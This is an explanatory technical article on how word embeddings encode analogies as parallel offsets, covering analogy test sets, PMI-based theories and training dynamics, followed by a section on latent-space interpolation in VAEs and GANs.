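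Other choices also shaped the results. Bolukbasi and colleagues used a different formula to search for pairs of words, and kept only the 50,000 most frequent words. With that cutoff, the formula paired doctor with midwife, but it returned gynecologist, which ranks 51,839th, when the vocabulary was expanded to 100,000 words. Researchers could also pick from a long list of candidates. In a 2019 paper on racial and religious bias, Manzini and colleagues accidentally entered a query backwards and still found a biased analogy to report. Nissim and colleagues found that one of the words reported in a later version of that paper ranked about 7,000th in the list of answers.

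### A broader test

The Google test covers few kinds of relation, and more than half of its semantic questions are about countries and capitals. Gladkova, Drozd and Matsuoka (2016), in *Analogy-based Detection of Morphological and Semantic Relations With Word Embeddings*, built a more balanced one, the Bigger Analogy Test Set (BATS). It has 40 relations with 50 word pairs each, which combine into nearly 100,000 questions. Ten relations belong to each of four types:

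- **Inflection:** grammatical forms of a word, such as student:students and follow:followed.
- **Derivation:** new words made with prefixes and suffixes, such as create:recreate and argue:argument.
- **Encyclopedic relations:** facts about the world, such as Athens:Greece and dog:bark.
- **Lexicographic relations:** links between meanings, such as sofa:couch, clean:dirty and car:engine.

For the grammatical relations, Gladkova and colleagues avoided words like "walks", which can be a noun or a verb. When a question had several good answers, they accepted more than one.

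GloVe vectors that scored 80.4 percent on the Google test scored 28.5 percent on BATS. Lee and colleagues argue that claims of linearity must be specific, and they cite the same contrast as support, using the 75 percent that GloVe's developers had reported as the higher score.

The average hides large differences between relations. Gladkova and colleagues give exact figures for vectors they compressed from a table of word counts, which did well and badly on the same relations as GloVe. With a window of three words, these vectors scored 77 percent on capitals, 71 percent on regular plurals and 61 percent on comparatives, but 16 percent on synonyms, 3 percent on animal sounds, and 0 percent on animals' shelters and on adding "-less" to a noun. They scored only 25 percent on male and female words, the relation in the king and queen example. A typical mistake was to answer "cherry is to red as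 potato is to what?" with "potatoes", which is a close neighbor of "potato" but not a color.

Distance explains part of this pattern. Rogers and colleagues found that accuracy on BATS fell as the right answer got farther from c. Inflected forms of a word usually have similar neighbors in text, while "govern" and "government" play different roles in a sentence, so their vectors are farther apart. An embedding may therefore contain a relation but score low on it because the right answers are far from c.

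### Better ways to find the answer

Several researchers replied to the low scores by changing the scoring rule. Levy and Goldberg noticed that one large similarity can swamp the other two. Asked "London is to England as Baghdad is to what?", the sum prefers Mosul to Iraq, because Mosul is so close to Baghdad that its weaker resemblance to England hardly matters. They proposed multiplying and dividing instead:

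cos(d, b) × cos(d, c) / (cos(d, a) + 0.001)

The small constant prevents division by zero, and cosines that could be negative are first rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. In vectors made from word counts, the sum ranks Mosul (0.244) above Iraq (0.217), while the new rule ranks Iraq (0.259) above Mosul (0.236). On the Google test, the new rule raised accuracy from 63 to 67 percent for word2vec embeddings and from 45 to 68 percent for the count vectors. This result supports the view that the embeddings preserve relations already present in the word counts. It provides less evidence about constant offsets, since the rule never adds an offset to a vector.

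Levy and Goldberg also tried ranking candidates by direction alone, using the cosine between d − c and b − a. Accuracy on the Google test fell to 15 percent, though it should have stayed high if parallel offsets were the main reason the usual method works. For "man is to woman as king is to what?", ranking by direction alone might return a feminine word, but not necessarily a royal one. On the SemEval task, where the candidate pairs are already related, it did better than the usual method, scoring 45 percent against 38 percent. So the direction of an offset carries information about the relation, but it isn't enough to pick one word out of a whole vocabulary.

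Drozd, Gladkova and Matsuoka (2016), in *Word Embeddings, Analogies, and Machine Learning*, used many example pairs instead of one. Their simpler method adds the average offset to c. The other trains a logistic regression, a linear classifier, to recognize the class of the answer, such as capital cities. It then multiplies the probability that a word belongs to that class by the word's similarity to c. In each round, they left out two of the 50 pairs, learned from the rest, and tested on the two. For skip-gram vectors on BATS, the accuracies in percent were:

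| Method | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One offset | 61.0 | 11.2 | 26.5 | 9.1 |
| Average offset | 69.8 | 15.2 | 34.6 | 9.6 |
| Classifier and similarity | 87.2 | 45.6 | 43.6 | 15.4 |

Averaging offsets, which had already helped Mikolov and colleagues, is the most direct test for a constant offset. Here it helped moderately with inflection and facts, and hardly at all with lexicographic relations. The classifier's much larger gain on derivation shows that the embeddings held information that a single offset missed. But a classifier tests whether a word's class can be read out linearly, which is possible without a constant offset. Rogers and colleagues found that the classifier method did equally well when it could return the input words.

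### Measuring the offsets directly

The most direct test is to measure the angles between offsets, without searching for an answer word. *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies* (Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst, 2019) explains that a true parallelogram requires opposite sides of equal length and all four words in one plane. No real embedding meets this standard exactly, so it is more useful to measure how parallel the offsets are compared with a suitable baseline.

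The choice of baseline matters because parallel offsets could reflect a difference between two classes of words, without any regular link between the words in each pair. If countries lie in one region of the space and capitals in another, any step from a country to a capital goes roughly the same way, whether it runs from France to Paris or from France to Beijing.

Fournier and colleagues measured both things. They first averaged the cosines between all the offsets in a relation. Then they shuffled the second words, so that France might go with Beijing, and compared the cosines of the true offsets with those of the shuffled ones. Their pairing consistency score is the probability that a randomly chosen cosine from the true set is higher than one from the shuffled set. A score of 0.5 means that the correct pairing makes no difference, and 1 means that it always does. For the Google News vectors,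 the results were:

| | Inflection | Derivation | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset method, input words excluded | 69% | 16% | 20% | 6% |
| Offset method, input words allowed | 10% | 0.5% | 20% | 0.6% |
| Average cosine, true pairs | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| Average cosine, shuffled pairs | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Pairing consistency | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

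When offsets are scaled to length 1, the average cosine between them is roughly the share of their squared length that lies along a common vector. About 30 percent of a typical inflectional offset's squared length is therefore shared, and the rest is specific to the word pair. The offsets are far from constant, but they are much more alike than offsets between randomly chosen words, which had an average cosine of 0.

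The evidence for a common direction is strongest for inflection. Pairing the words correctly matters a great deal, and inflection had the highest pairing consistency in five of the six embeddings that Fournier and colleagues compared. Plurals and verb forms therefore have a common direction, although the analogy test exaggerates how well that direction works.

For derivational relations, the analogy test instead understates how consistent the offsets are. These relations score lower than encyclopedic ones but have higher pairing consistency. Their shared direction is still too weak to rely on for a single word. When Rogers and colleagues tried to derive "remarry" from "marry" using the offsets of ten other verbs that take "re-", only the offset from "apply" to "reapply" worked. The offset from "tell" to "retell" gave "betrothed", and the one from "acquire" to "reacquire" gave "fiancée".

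Encyclopedic offsets are nearly as parallel after shuffling as before, so they mostly share a direction from one class of words to another. The method may therefore succeed on capitals because the offset moves the search toward capital cities, and closeness to France then selects Paris. The figures average ten relations, though, so the pairing may be more regular for countries and capitals than for animals and their sounds.

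Lexicographic relations show almost no common direction, and some cannot have one. Synonymy is symmetric, so a constant offset v that leads from sofa to couch must also lead from couch to sofa. Then v equals −v, so v is zero. Relations that map many words to one have a similar problem, because if the same offset led from both turtle and snake to reptile, turtle and snake would have the same vector.

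## Why word counts produce parallel offsets

Word2vec's training only makes some dot products larger and others smaller, depending on which words occur near each other. The training objective has no term for offsets, but the offsets for plurals and verb forms still share a direction, so the explanation has to lie in the word counts and in how dot products relate to them.

### What word2vec and GloVe fit

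Pointwise mutual information (PMI) compares how often two words occur near each other with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c))] = log [p(c | w) / p(c)]

If "crown" makes up one in 10,000 words of a text but one in 500 of the words near "king", the ratio is 20 and the PMI is log 20, or about 3.0. A PMI of 0 means the two words appear near each other as often as they would by chance, and a negative PMI means they do so less often.

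Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, showed that skip-gram with negative sampling implicitly factorizes a table of these values, shifted by a constant. To factorize a table here means to find a vector for each row and each column whose dot products reproduce the entries. Write x for the dot product u_c · v_w, and k for the number of noise words per real pair. Averaged over the text, the pair (w, c) contributes

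p(w, c) log σ(x) + k p(w) p(c) log σ(−x)

to the training objective. The first term comes from real pairs and the second from noise. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives p(w, c)(1 − σ(x)) = k p(w) p(c) σ(x). Since σ(x)/(1 − σ(x)) equals e^x, the best value is

u_c · v_w = PMI(w, c) − log k

With five noise words, log k is 1.6, so the ideal dot product for king and crown is about 1.4. This derivation assumes that noise words are drawn in proportion to their frequency, whereas word2vec draws them in proportion to their frequency raised to the power 0.75. This adds a term that depends only on the context word c, so it cancels when we subtract queen's dot product with c from king's.

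GloVe fits the logarithms of the counts directly. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives its objective, where X_wc is the number of times c occurs near w:

Σ f(X_wc) (v_w · u_c + b_w + b_c − log X_wc)²

Training adjusts the vectors and the numbers b, one for each word and one for each context word, to minimize this sum. The weight f(X) is (X/100)^0.75 for counts below 100 and 1 for all other counts. A pair that occurs together ten times gets a weight of about 0.18, which limits the influence of noisy small counts. If the b's account for the overall frequencies of the words, the dot product only has to fit PMI, up to a constant. Researchers call such a model log-bilinear because the logarithm of a count is linear in the word vector when the context vector is fixed, and vice versa.

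### From equal ratios to equal offsets

GloVe's developers, Pennington and colleagues, conjectured in 2014 that an analogy corresponds to a pattern of ratios. For king, queen, man and woman, the condition is

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

for every context word x. Lee gives some examples. Both ratios are close to 1 for words like "sleep", "the" and "food", and they differ from 1 for words like "he", "she" and "dress". With invented numbers, suppose "she" makes up 1 percent of the words near man, 4 percent near woman, 0.5 percent near king and 2 percent near queen. Both ratios are then one quarter, although "she" is half as common near the royal words.

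Ethayarajh and colleagues proved that the conjecture holds for skip-gram when the dot products fit the shifted PMI values exactly. For any context word x,

(v_king − v_queen) · u_x = PMI(king, x) − PMI(queen, x) = log [p(x | king) / p(x | queen)]

because log k and p(x) both cancel. The same is true of man and woman. If the two ratios are equal for every x, then

[(v_king − v_queen) − (v_man − v_woman)] · u_x = 0

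for every context vector u_x. When the context vectors span the whole space, only the zero vector has a zero dot product with all of them. The bracket is therefore zero, and the two offsets are equal.

Being female multiplies the probability of "she" by four in both pairs. The logarithm is essential because it turns this shared factor into a shared difference.

The proof requires an exact fit, which real embeddings cannot achieve. A vocabulary of 10,000 words has a PMI table with 100 million entries, while two 200-dimensional vectors per word have only 4 million adjustable numbers. The ratio condition is also an idealization. The ratio for "Elizabeth", for example, is probably much further from 1 between "queen" and "king" than between "woman" and "man". It is also not obvious why the ratios should match for so many context words.

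### Vectors made from counts alone

The pattern can appear without the factorization. Levy and Goldberg gave each word a long vector with one entry for every context word, and Lee describes the entry for x as PMI(w, x). The offset between king and queen is therefore the list of log ratios for all context words. If these ratios match those for man and woman, the offsets are equal by definition.

These count vectors can solve analogies. With Levy and Goldberg's multiplying rule, they did about as well as word2vec on the Google test, but they did worse than word2vec with the ordinary offset method.

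Much of the structure behind parallel offsets is therefore already in the statistics of text, and a model that fits the logarithms of those statistics with dot products will tend to reproduce it, whether or not the model is a neural network. Word2vec's success shows that a simple network can preserve this structure in a few hundred dimensions. It is weaker evidence about what a deep network does with information in its middle layers, where dot products don't have to match log counts.

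### Three explanations and their weak points

Several groups have tried to explain why the ratios match, or why short vectors preserve the match.

Arora and colleagues proposed a model in which text comes from a random walk. At each moment the topic is a point on a sphere, the "discourse vector", which drifts slowly as the text proceeds. The probability of writing a word w is proportional to the exponential of the dot product between the discourse vector and v_w. Neighboring words come from almost the same discourse vector, so two words meet often if both have large dot products with the same topics. Averaging over all topics in d dimensions gives, approximately,

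log p(w, c) = ‖v_w + v_c‖² / 2d − 2 log Z

log p(w) = ‖v_w‖² / 2d − log Z

where Z is a constant. Subtracting log p(w) and log p(c) from the first line leaves PMI(w, c) = v_w · v_c / d, so in this model PMI has a good approximation with short vectors.

The model also assumes that word vectors spread out about equally in every direction. If g is the difference between two offsets, the sum of (g · v_x)² over all words x is then roughly a constant times ‖g‖². This sum measures how much the ratios differ, so when the ratios are close, the offsets are close too.

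Real word vectors do not spread out so evenly. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite measurements by Mimno and Thompson that contradict this assumption for skip-gram. Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, object that the model uses one vector per word where word2vec uses two. If each word had a single vector, its PMI with itself would be proportional to the vector's squared length and could never be negative. More generally, the PMI table would have no negative eigenvalues, but for typical text it has some.

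Allen and Hospedales offer a different account, based on paraphrase. They call "king" a paraphrase of "man" and "royal" together if the words near "king" have the same distribution as the words near "man" and "royal" when those two appear together. Gittens and colleagues had proposed a similar idea in 2017, but their derivation required all words to be equally common.

For the analogy, the relevant paraphrase is between two pairs, {man, queen} and {woman, king}. Write D(a, b) for the PMI of a and b, and D(a, b | c) for the same quantity computed only over windows that contain c. For every context word c,

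PMI(queen, c) − PMI(king, c) + PMI(man, c) − PMI(woman, c) = log [p(c | man, queen) / p(c | woman, king)] + D(woman, king | c) − D(man, queen | c) − D(woman, king) + D(man, queen)

The logarithm on the right is the paraphrase error, which is zero if both pairs predict c equally well. The remaining four terms are the dependence error. They cancel if woman and king are about as statistically dependent on each other as man and queen are, both in general and near c. The shift by log k cancels because each side of the analogy has two words, but it would remain in man + royal = king, which has two words on one side and one on the other.

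This equation holds exactly for any four words, related or not, as long as the probabilities are above zero, so it cannot predict which analogies will work. It does identify the statistics that must match. Allen and Hospedales computed the errors for the king analogy on a small corpus and found that the total was smallest for queen, as it should be. Ethayarajh and colleagues complain that there is no systematic evidence beyond such examples. Allen and Hospedales also assume, without proving it for word2vec, that compressing the PMI table into short vectors roughly preserves sums. *Bidirectional Attention as a Mixture of Continuous Word Experts* (2023) extends the paraphrase argument to CBOW, and to one kind of attention layer under much stronger assumptions.

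Ethayarajh and colleagues look for a condition on the four words alone, without reference to every context word. Their central quantity is PMI(x, y) + log p(x, y), which simplifies to

log [p(x | y) p(y | x)]

They assume that each word's context vector is a fixed multiple λ of its word vector, and that every word has the same probability ρ of appearing near another copy of itself. Replacing the dot products in ‖v_x − v_y‖² with PMI values then gives

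λ ‖v_x − v_y‖² = 2 log ρ − log [p(x | y) p(y | x)]

Opposite sides of a parallelogram have equal lengths, so log [p(x | y) p(y | x)] must be the same for king and queen as for man and woman, and the same for king and man as for queen and woman.

Four points whose opposite sides are equal in length need not form a parallelogram, as Allen and Hospedales pointed out, so Ethayarajh and colleagues now also require the points to lie in one plane. These conditions are necessary for a parallelogram but still do not guarantee one. For example, the points x₁ = (0, 0), y₁ = (3, 1), x₂ = (1, 1) and y₂ = (4, 0) lie in one plane and their opposite sides are equal in length, but the offsets from x to y are (3, 1) and (3, −1), which are not parallel.

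Ethayarajh and colleagues measured the quantity across the word pairs in each category of the Google test, using skip-gram vectors trained on Wikipedia. As predicted, analogy accuracy was lower where the quantity varied more from pair to pair, with a correlation of −0.70. For common capitals the variance was 0.35 and accuracy was 95 percent, while for currencies the variance was 4.0 and accuracy was 9 percent. Frequency probably explains part of this. A country and its capital appeared together a median of about 3,400 times in the text, but a country and its currency only 19 times, and rare pairs have noisier counts and are fitted less accurately. The quantity's predicted relation with squared distance was moderate, with a correlation of 0.50 over randomly chosen word pairs.

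### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, derive the ratio condition from a simple model of words. Each word is a list of d binary attributes, such as male or female, royal or common, and singular or plural, with each attribute coded as +1 or −1. Each attribute affects a word's neighbors independently of the others. In the simplest version, where the two values of every attribute are equally common, the co-occurrence ratio of words i and j is a product:

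M(i, j) = p(i, j) / (p(i) p(j)) = (1 + s₁ a_i1 a_j1) × (1 + s₂ a_i2 a_j2) × … × (1 + s_d a_id a_jd)

Here a_ik is the value of attribute k for word i, and s_k, between 0 and 1, is the strength of that attribute. If two words agree on attribute k, their ratio is multiplied by 1 + s_k, and if they disagree, by 1 − s_k.

This implies the ratio condition. King and queen differ only in gender, so when we divide p(x | king) by p(x | queen), every factor except the one for gender cancels. The result depends only on the gender of x, so dividing p(x | man) by p(x | woman) gives the same ratio.

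Two attributes are enough to show how this becomes a parallelogram. Let m be +1 for male words and −1 for female ones, and let r be +1 for royal words and −1 for common ones. Taking the logarithm of M turns the product into a sum:

log M(i, j) = log(1 + s_m m_i m_j) + log(1 + s_r r_i r_j)

Since m_i m_j is either 1 or −1, the first term takes only two values. We can therefore write it as a constant plus γ_m m_i m_j, where γ_m is half the difference between log(1 + s_m) and log(1 − s_m). The same works for royalty, which gives

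log M(i, j) = constant + γ_m m_i m_j + γ_r r_i r_j

Vectors with coordinates √γ_m m and √γ_r r, plus a third coordinate that is the same for all words, reproduce this table. The first two coordinates are fixed multiples of m and r, so the vector arithmetic can be done on the attributes themselves. King − man + woman has m = 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 and r = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, which are queen's values, so the four word vectors form a parallelogram.

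Without the logarithm, we have to multiply out the brackets instead:

M(i, j) = 1 + s_m m_i m_j + s_r r_i r_j + s_m s_r (m_i r_i)(m_j r_j)

The last term requires an extra coordinate proportional to the product m × r, and this one does not obey the analogy:

| | m (male) | r (royal) | m × r |
|---|---|---|---|
| man | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| woman | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| king | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| queen | −1 | 1 | −1 |
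| king − man + woman | −1 | 1 | 3 |

In the product coordinate, king − man + woman gives 3, while queen has −1. The effect of this mismatch depends on the strengths. With s_m = 0.36 and s_r = 0.64, queen's vector is (1, −0.6, 0.8, −0.48) and king − man + woman is (1, −0.6, 0.8, 1.44), which is a distance of 1.54 from king and 1.92 from queen. Yang and colleagues separate the constant part of an offset from a correction that changes sign with the context. The product coordinate is an example of that correction, and it makes the step from male to female different for royal and common words.

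Taking the logarithm removes the product terms for any number of attributes. If the two values of an attribute have unequal frequencies, log M also contains terms that each depend on a single word, but each word's vector is still a constant plus a weighted sum of its attributes. In the model, this additive composition comes entirely from the independence of the attributes and the use of logarithms.

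### Embedding dimension and tests on Wikipedia

The number of dimensions determines which of these coordinates an embedding contains. The best K-dimensional approximation of a symmetric table keeps the K eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues. An eigenvector here is a pattern of values across the vocabulary, and its eigenvalue measures how much of the table the pattern accounts for. In the two-attribute example without logarithms, the eigenvalues are proportional to 1 for the constant, 0.64 for royalty, 0.36 for gender and 0.23 for the product. With two dimensions, the embedding contains royalty but not gender, so king and queen have the same vector. A third dimension adds gender and makes the parallelogram exact, but a fourth adds the product coordinate, which makes it inexact again.

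With more attributes, a product coordinate can enter the embedding before one of the attributes does. If two attributes have strengths 0.8 and 0.7, their product has strength 0.56 and enters before gender, which has strength 0.36. No choice of K then includes every attribute and excludes every product. With logarithms, the product coordinates have eigenvalue zero. In simulations with eight attributes of varying strength, Korchinski and colleagues found that accuracy for the log table reached 100 percent once the embedding had eight dimensions, while accuracy for the raw ratios rose and then fell as dimensions were added.

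They ran the same comparison on Wikipedia with a vocabulary of 10,000 words and the Google analogy test. Before taking logarithms they added 0.01 to each ratio, because many pairs of words never occur together and log 0 is undefined. Accuracy rose as they added the first dimensions, and different relations became solvable at different points. Accuracy was higher with the log table than with the raw ratios, and it levelled off at high dimensions, as the model predicts. The eigenvalues of the Wikipedia table also varied widely. In the random-walk model, where word vectors fill all directions evenly, the eigenvalues should be nearly identical.

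Real vocabularies do not contain a word for every combination of attributes, so Korchinski and colleagues also tested an incomplete vocabulary. They kept a random 15 percent of the 4,096 words that 12 attributes allow, which removed more than 97 percent of the table's entries. They also multiplied the entries by random noise, and accuracy was still excellent with 12 or more dimensions. The attributes remain detectable because each one affects a whole row of the table, while independent errors in single entries largely average out. The noise does lower accuracy when the embedding has too many dimensions, because it then includes eigenvectors that are mostly noise.

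The same reasoning explains a 2020 experiment in which Chiang and colleagues removed from their training text every sentence that contained both words of a related pair, such as king and queen, and found that the analogies still worked. Korchinski and colleagues repeated this on the Wikipedia table by setting the entries for such pairs to zero, and accuracy barely changed.

In their model, king's row of the co-occurrence table has one entry for queen and 2^d − 1 entries for other words. Deleting all the male–female pairs, such as king–queen, leaves nearly all of those other entries unchanged. Half of all words are male and half are female, and king's co-occurrence with every one of them reflects its gender. The deletion changes the table by an amount on the order of √(2^d), while the eigenvalues for the attributes are on the order of 2^d. For eight attributes, that is roughly 16 against 256.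 The embedding can therefore place king and queen by their relations to the rest of the vocabulary, even without data on how often the two appear together.

The experiment is good evidence against the idea that word2vec memorizes related pairs, but it does not establish that real attributes are independent. The measured offsets suggest that they are only partly independent. In the noiseless model, all offsets for a relation are identical, whereas Fournier and colleagues found them far from constant, even for inflection. Korchinski and colleagues also note that the model leaves out words with several meanings, such as "bank", and attributes that form a hierarchy. Some words are neutral on an attribute, as "table" is on gender, but adding a third value for such words preserves the model's main structure.

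### How training arrives at these directions

Theories based on PMI have trouble explaining the effects of compression. Levy and Goldberg factorized the PMI table directly into short vectors, using a standard method called singular value decomposition (SVD). These vectors were as good as word2vec's at judging word similarity but worse at analogies. Levy and Goldberg suspected that the difference came from how word2vec weights different word pairs.

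Karkada, Simon and colleagues (2025) explain the difference in *Closed-Form Training Dynamics Reveal Learned Features and Linear Structure in Word2Vec-like Models*. SVD minimizes squared error, and the PMI of two words that almost never appear together is hugely negative, so SVD mainly fits those pairs. Word2vec starts with small vectors and stops training long before its dot products could reach such values.

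Karkada and colleagues replaced word2vec's objective with a simpler approximation that is accurate when dot products are small, and used a single vector per word. With suitable weights on the word pairs, training this version is equivalent to factorizing the table

M*(i, j) = 2 [p(i, j) − p(i) p(j)] / [p(i, j) + p(i) p(j)]

For pairs that meet about as often as chance predicts, M* is close to PMI. If a pair meets twice as often as chance, M* is 0.67 and PMI is 0.69. But when a pair never meets, M* is −2, whereas PMI is minus infinity. They trained 200-dimensional vectors for 10,000 words on 2 billion words of Wikipedia and tested them on the Google analogies:

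| Method | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Word2vec | 68.0 |
| Simplified word2vec | 65.1 |
| SVD of M* | 66.3 |
| SVD of PMI, with negative values set to 0 | 50.6 |
| SVD of PMI | 8.4 |

A direct calculation from word counts, with no neural network or gradual training, therefore scores within two percentage points of word2vec. PMI's low score shows that a method with the right statistics must also limit the influence of word pairs that rarely occur together.

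M* is not exactly a logarithm, so it does not remove the product coordinate entirely. In the two-attribute example with strengths 0.36 and 0.64, the product term has a coefficient of about 0.04 in M*, compared with 0.23 for the raw ratios, so the parallelogram nearly closes.

Because the simplified model has an exact solution, Karkada and colleagues could also work out the order in which it learns. If the vectors start out very small, training picks up the eigenvectors of M* one at a time, from the largest eigenvalue down. Each direction stays near zero for a while, grows quickly and then levels off. The time this takes for an eigenvalue λ and a starting variance s² is

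τ = (1/λ) log(λ / s²)

so a direction with twice the eigenvalue appears in roughly half the time. Stopping early gives nearly the same result as using fewer dimensions. In the Wikipedia vectors, the first three directions corresponded to biography, government and geography, while later ones, such as the hundredth, had no clear meaning.

The offset for a relation was usually a combination of a handful of these directions, plus smaller contributions from many others. For the offset between verb forms such as "going" and "went", several of the main directions related to history or change over time. The offsets for the word pairs in a relation behaved like random vectors with one shared vector added to each. The shared vector became clearer as the model learned its first directions, but later directions added more noise than signal and made the offsets less alike.

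Analogy accuracy did not always fall when this happened, because adding dimensions moves words farther apart and leaves fewer other words near the correct answer. Japan + Paris − France can land farther from Tokyo than before and still have Tokyo as its nearest neighbor.

### Attributes that vary continuously

Parallel offsets are what word counts produce when attributes are binary. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, applied the same reasoning to attributes that vary continuously, such as the time of year. In Wikipedia, how often two months occur together depends mainly on how many months apart they are. The eigenvectors of a table with this symmetry are sines and cosines, so the two largest coordinates for a month at time t, measured in months, are proportional to

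cos(2πt/12) and sin(2πt/12)

which puts the months on a circle. They found this circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia, as well as in large language models.

Karkada and colleagues also deleted the entries that seem to produce the circle, the co-occurrences between different months, and 1,000-dimensional embeddings still placed the months in a circle in the right order. The use of words like "ski", "beach" and "hurricane" varies with the seasons too, and each month's co-occurrences with them are enough to determine its position. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to produce the circle, but number words such as "one" and "seventeen" were not.

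When the months are arranged on a circle, the relation "one month later" has no constant offset, because the step from January to February points in the opposite direction to the step from July to August. So the statistical argument that predicts a shared direction for gender also predicts that some other concepts will not have one.

Historical years form an open curve rather than a circle, because time does not repeat in a cycle. The step from one year to the next changes direction along the curve, but a linear readout, which is a weighted sum of the coordinates, can still recover the year. Its error falls as it uses more coordinates.

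## Interpolating between datapoints in VAEs and GANs

Image generators are a separate source of evidence because they do not learn from word counts, and so the statistics that produce parallel offsets in word embeddings do not directly explain their latent spaces. Most of the early results came from variational autoencoders (VAEs) and generative adversarial networks (GANs), whose training objectives explain much of what researchers saw.

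### Training a VAE

Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced the VAE, which consists of two networks. The encoder takes a picture x and produces two numbers for each latent dimension, a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The model then draws a latent vector at random around the mean:

z = μ + σε

Here ε is a fresh vector of standard normal noise, and the multiplication is entry by entry. The decoder maps z to an approximation of x. Because all the randomness is in ε, the error in the rebuilt picture can be used to correct μ and σ, so both networks can be trained together.

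Training maximizes

E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term rewards accurate rebuilding. The second is a penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, for the gap between the encoder's distribution q for this picture and a fixed distribution p(z), the prior. The prior is usually a standard normal distribution, and the penalty for each dimension is then

½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − log σ²)

This is 0 when μ = 0 and σ = 1. For a precise code far from the origin, with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1, it is about 3.8.

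The reconstruction term favors a precise code for each picture, well away from the others, while the penalty term widens each code and pulls it toward the origin. Bowman, Vilnis and colleagues (2015), in *Generating Sentences from a Continuous Space*, explain that without the penalty σ would shrink almost to zero and the codes would be isolated points. With the penalty, each example occupies a soft region, and the decoder has to produce sensible output from every point that is reasonably probable under the prior.

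### Training a GAN

A GAN has no encoder. Its generator G turns a random vector z into a picture, and a second network, the discriminator D, estimates the probability that a picture is real. The two networks play a game:

min_G max_D E[log D(x)] + E[log(1 − D(G(z)))]

The first average is over real pictures x, and the second is over latent vectors z drawn from a fixed prior. Training adjusts the discriminator to increase the sum by telling real pictures from generated ones, and adjusts the generator to decrease it by producing pictures that the discriminator classifies as real. *Generative Adversarial Networks* (2014) proves that this game reaches its optimum when the generated pictures have the same distribution as the real ones, assuming networks of unlimited capacity. In practice the generator usually maximizes log D(G(z)) instead. *Generative Adversarial Text to Image Synthesis* (2016)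 explains that the first generated pictures are so poor that the discriminator rejects them with high confidence, and the original formula then gives the generator little to learn from.

In a VAE, a latent vector encodes a particular picture, and users normally take the mean μ as that vector. In a GAN, the latent vector is random noise that the generator learns to turn into a picture. Finding the latent vector of a given photograph in a GAN requires a search or an additional trained encoder, so GAN demonstrations often interpolate between two generated pictures rather than two real ones.

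Neither objective mentions paths between latent vectors. Both do require that typical draws from the prior decode to realistic pictures.

### Blending latent vectors

Linear interpolation takes three steps:

1. Choose two latent vectors z₀ and z₁, by encoding two pictures or by drawing from the prior.
2. Compute z(t) = (1 − t)z₀ + tz₁ for evenly spaced values of t from 0 to 1.
3. Decode each z(t).

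With z₀ = (2, 0) and z₁ = (0, 4), for example, the point a quarter of the way along is (1.5, 1).

The same idea works for more than two pictures. A blend of three is w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃, where the weights are non-negative and add up to 1, and the possible blends fill a triangle. For four pictures at the corners of a square grid, the point a fraction s across and t down is

(1 − s)(1 − t)z_A + s(1 − t)z_B + (1 − s)t z_C + st z_D

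*Sampling Generative Networks* (White, 2016) uses a similar grid, the J-diagram, that starts from only three pictures, A, B and C. The fourth corner is B + C − A, the formula for word analogies, and interpolation fills in the rest.

Averaging the pixels of two pictures gives a different result from averaging their latent vectors. Suppose each picture is a black strip with one white dot, and the decoder puts the dot at position z. Averaging the pictures for z = 2 and z = 8 gives two gray dots. Decoding the average latent vector, z = 5, gives a single white dot halfway between them.

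If the decoder were a linear function plus a constant, G(z(t)) would equal (1 − t)G(z₀) + tG(z₁), and latent interpolation would always give the same result as pixel averaging. A good latent blend is therefore evidence that the decoder is non-linear. *Optimizing the Latent Space of Generative Networks* (2017) compares the two methods on faces and bedrooms. The faces slowly rotate along the latent path, and the difference from pixel averaging is clearest near the middle.

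### Early demonstrations

Kingma and Welling trained VAEs with two latent dimensions on handwritten digits and on photographs of faces, and decoded a grid of latent vectors to show how one picture turns into another. To choose the grid's coordinates, they took evenly spaced probabilities and applied the inverse CDF of the normal distribution, so that 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 become −1.28, −0.52, 0, 0.52 and 1.28. Each row of the grid is still a straight line in the latent space, but the steps are shorter near the center, where the prior density is higher.

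The best-known GAN example is from Radford, Metz and Chintala's *Unsupervised Representation Learning with Deep Convolutional Generative Adversarial Networks* (2015). Their design, DCGAN, turned a latent vector of 100 uniformly distributed random numbers into a 64-by-64-pixel picture. After training it on about 3 million bedroom photographs, they interpolated between nine random latent vectors, and every picture along the way looked plausibly like a bedroom. In one sequence, a room without a window slowly gained a giant one, and in another, what appeared to be a television turned into a window.

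Radford and colleagues offered these pictures mainly as evidence against memorization. A generator that had stored its training pictures should jump abruptly from one to the next. They had also removed about 275,000 near-duplicates from the training set. They also concluded that if a walk through the latent space adds or removes whole objects, the model has learned relevant representations. But they judged the sequences by eye and didn't measure smoothness or realism along the paths. One sequence, in which a television becomes a window, shows that a smooth path need not follow any one concept.

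Bowman and colleagues interpolated between sentences. They trained a VAE on about 80 million sentences from books, with recurrent networks as encoder and decoder. One path began at "i want to talk to you", passed through "i want to be with you", and ended at "she didn't want to be with him". All the sentences in their VAE examples were grammatical. An ordinary autoencoder, without the prior, did much worse. Between a sentence about buying groceries and one about horses, it produced "horses are to buy any animal".

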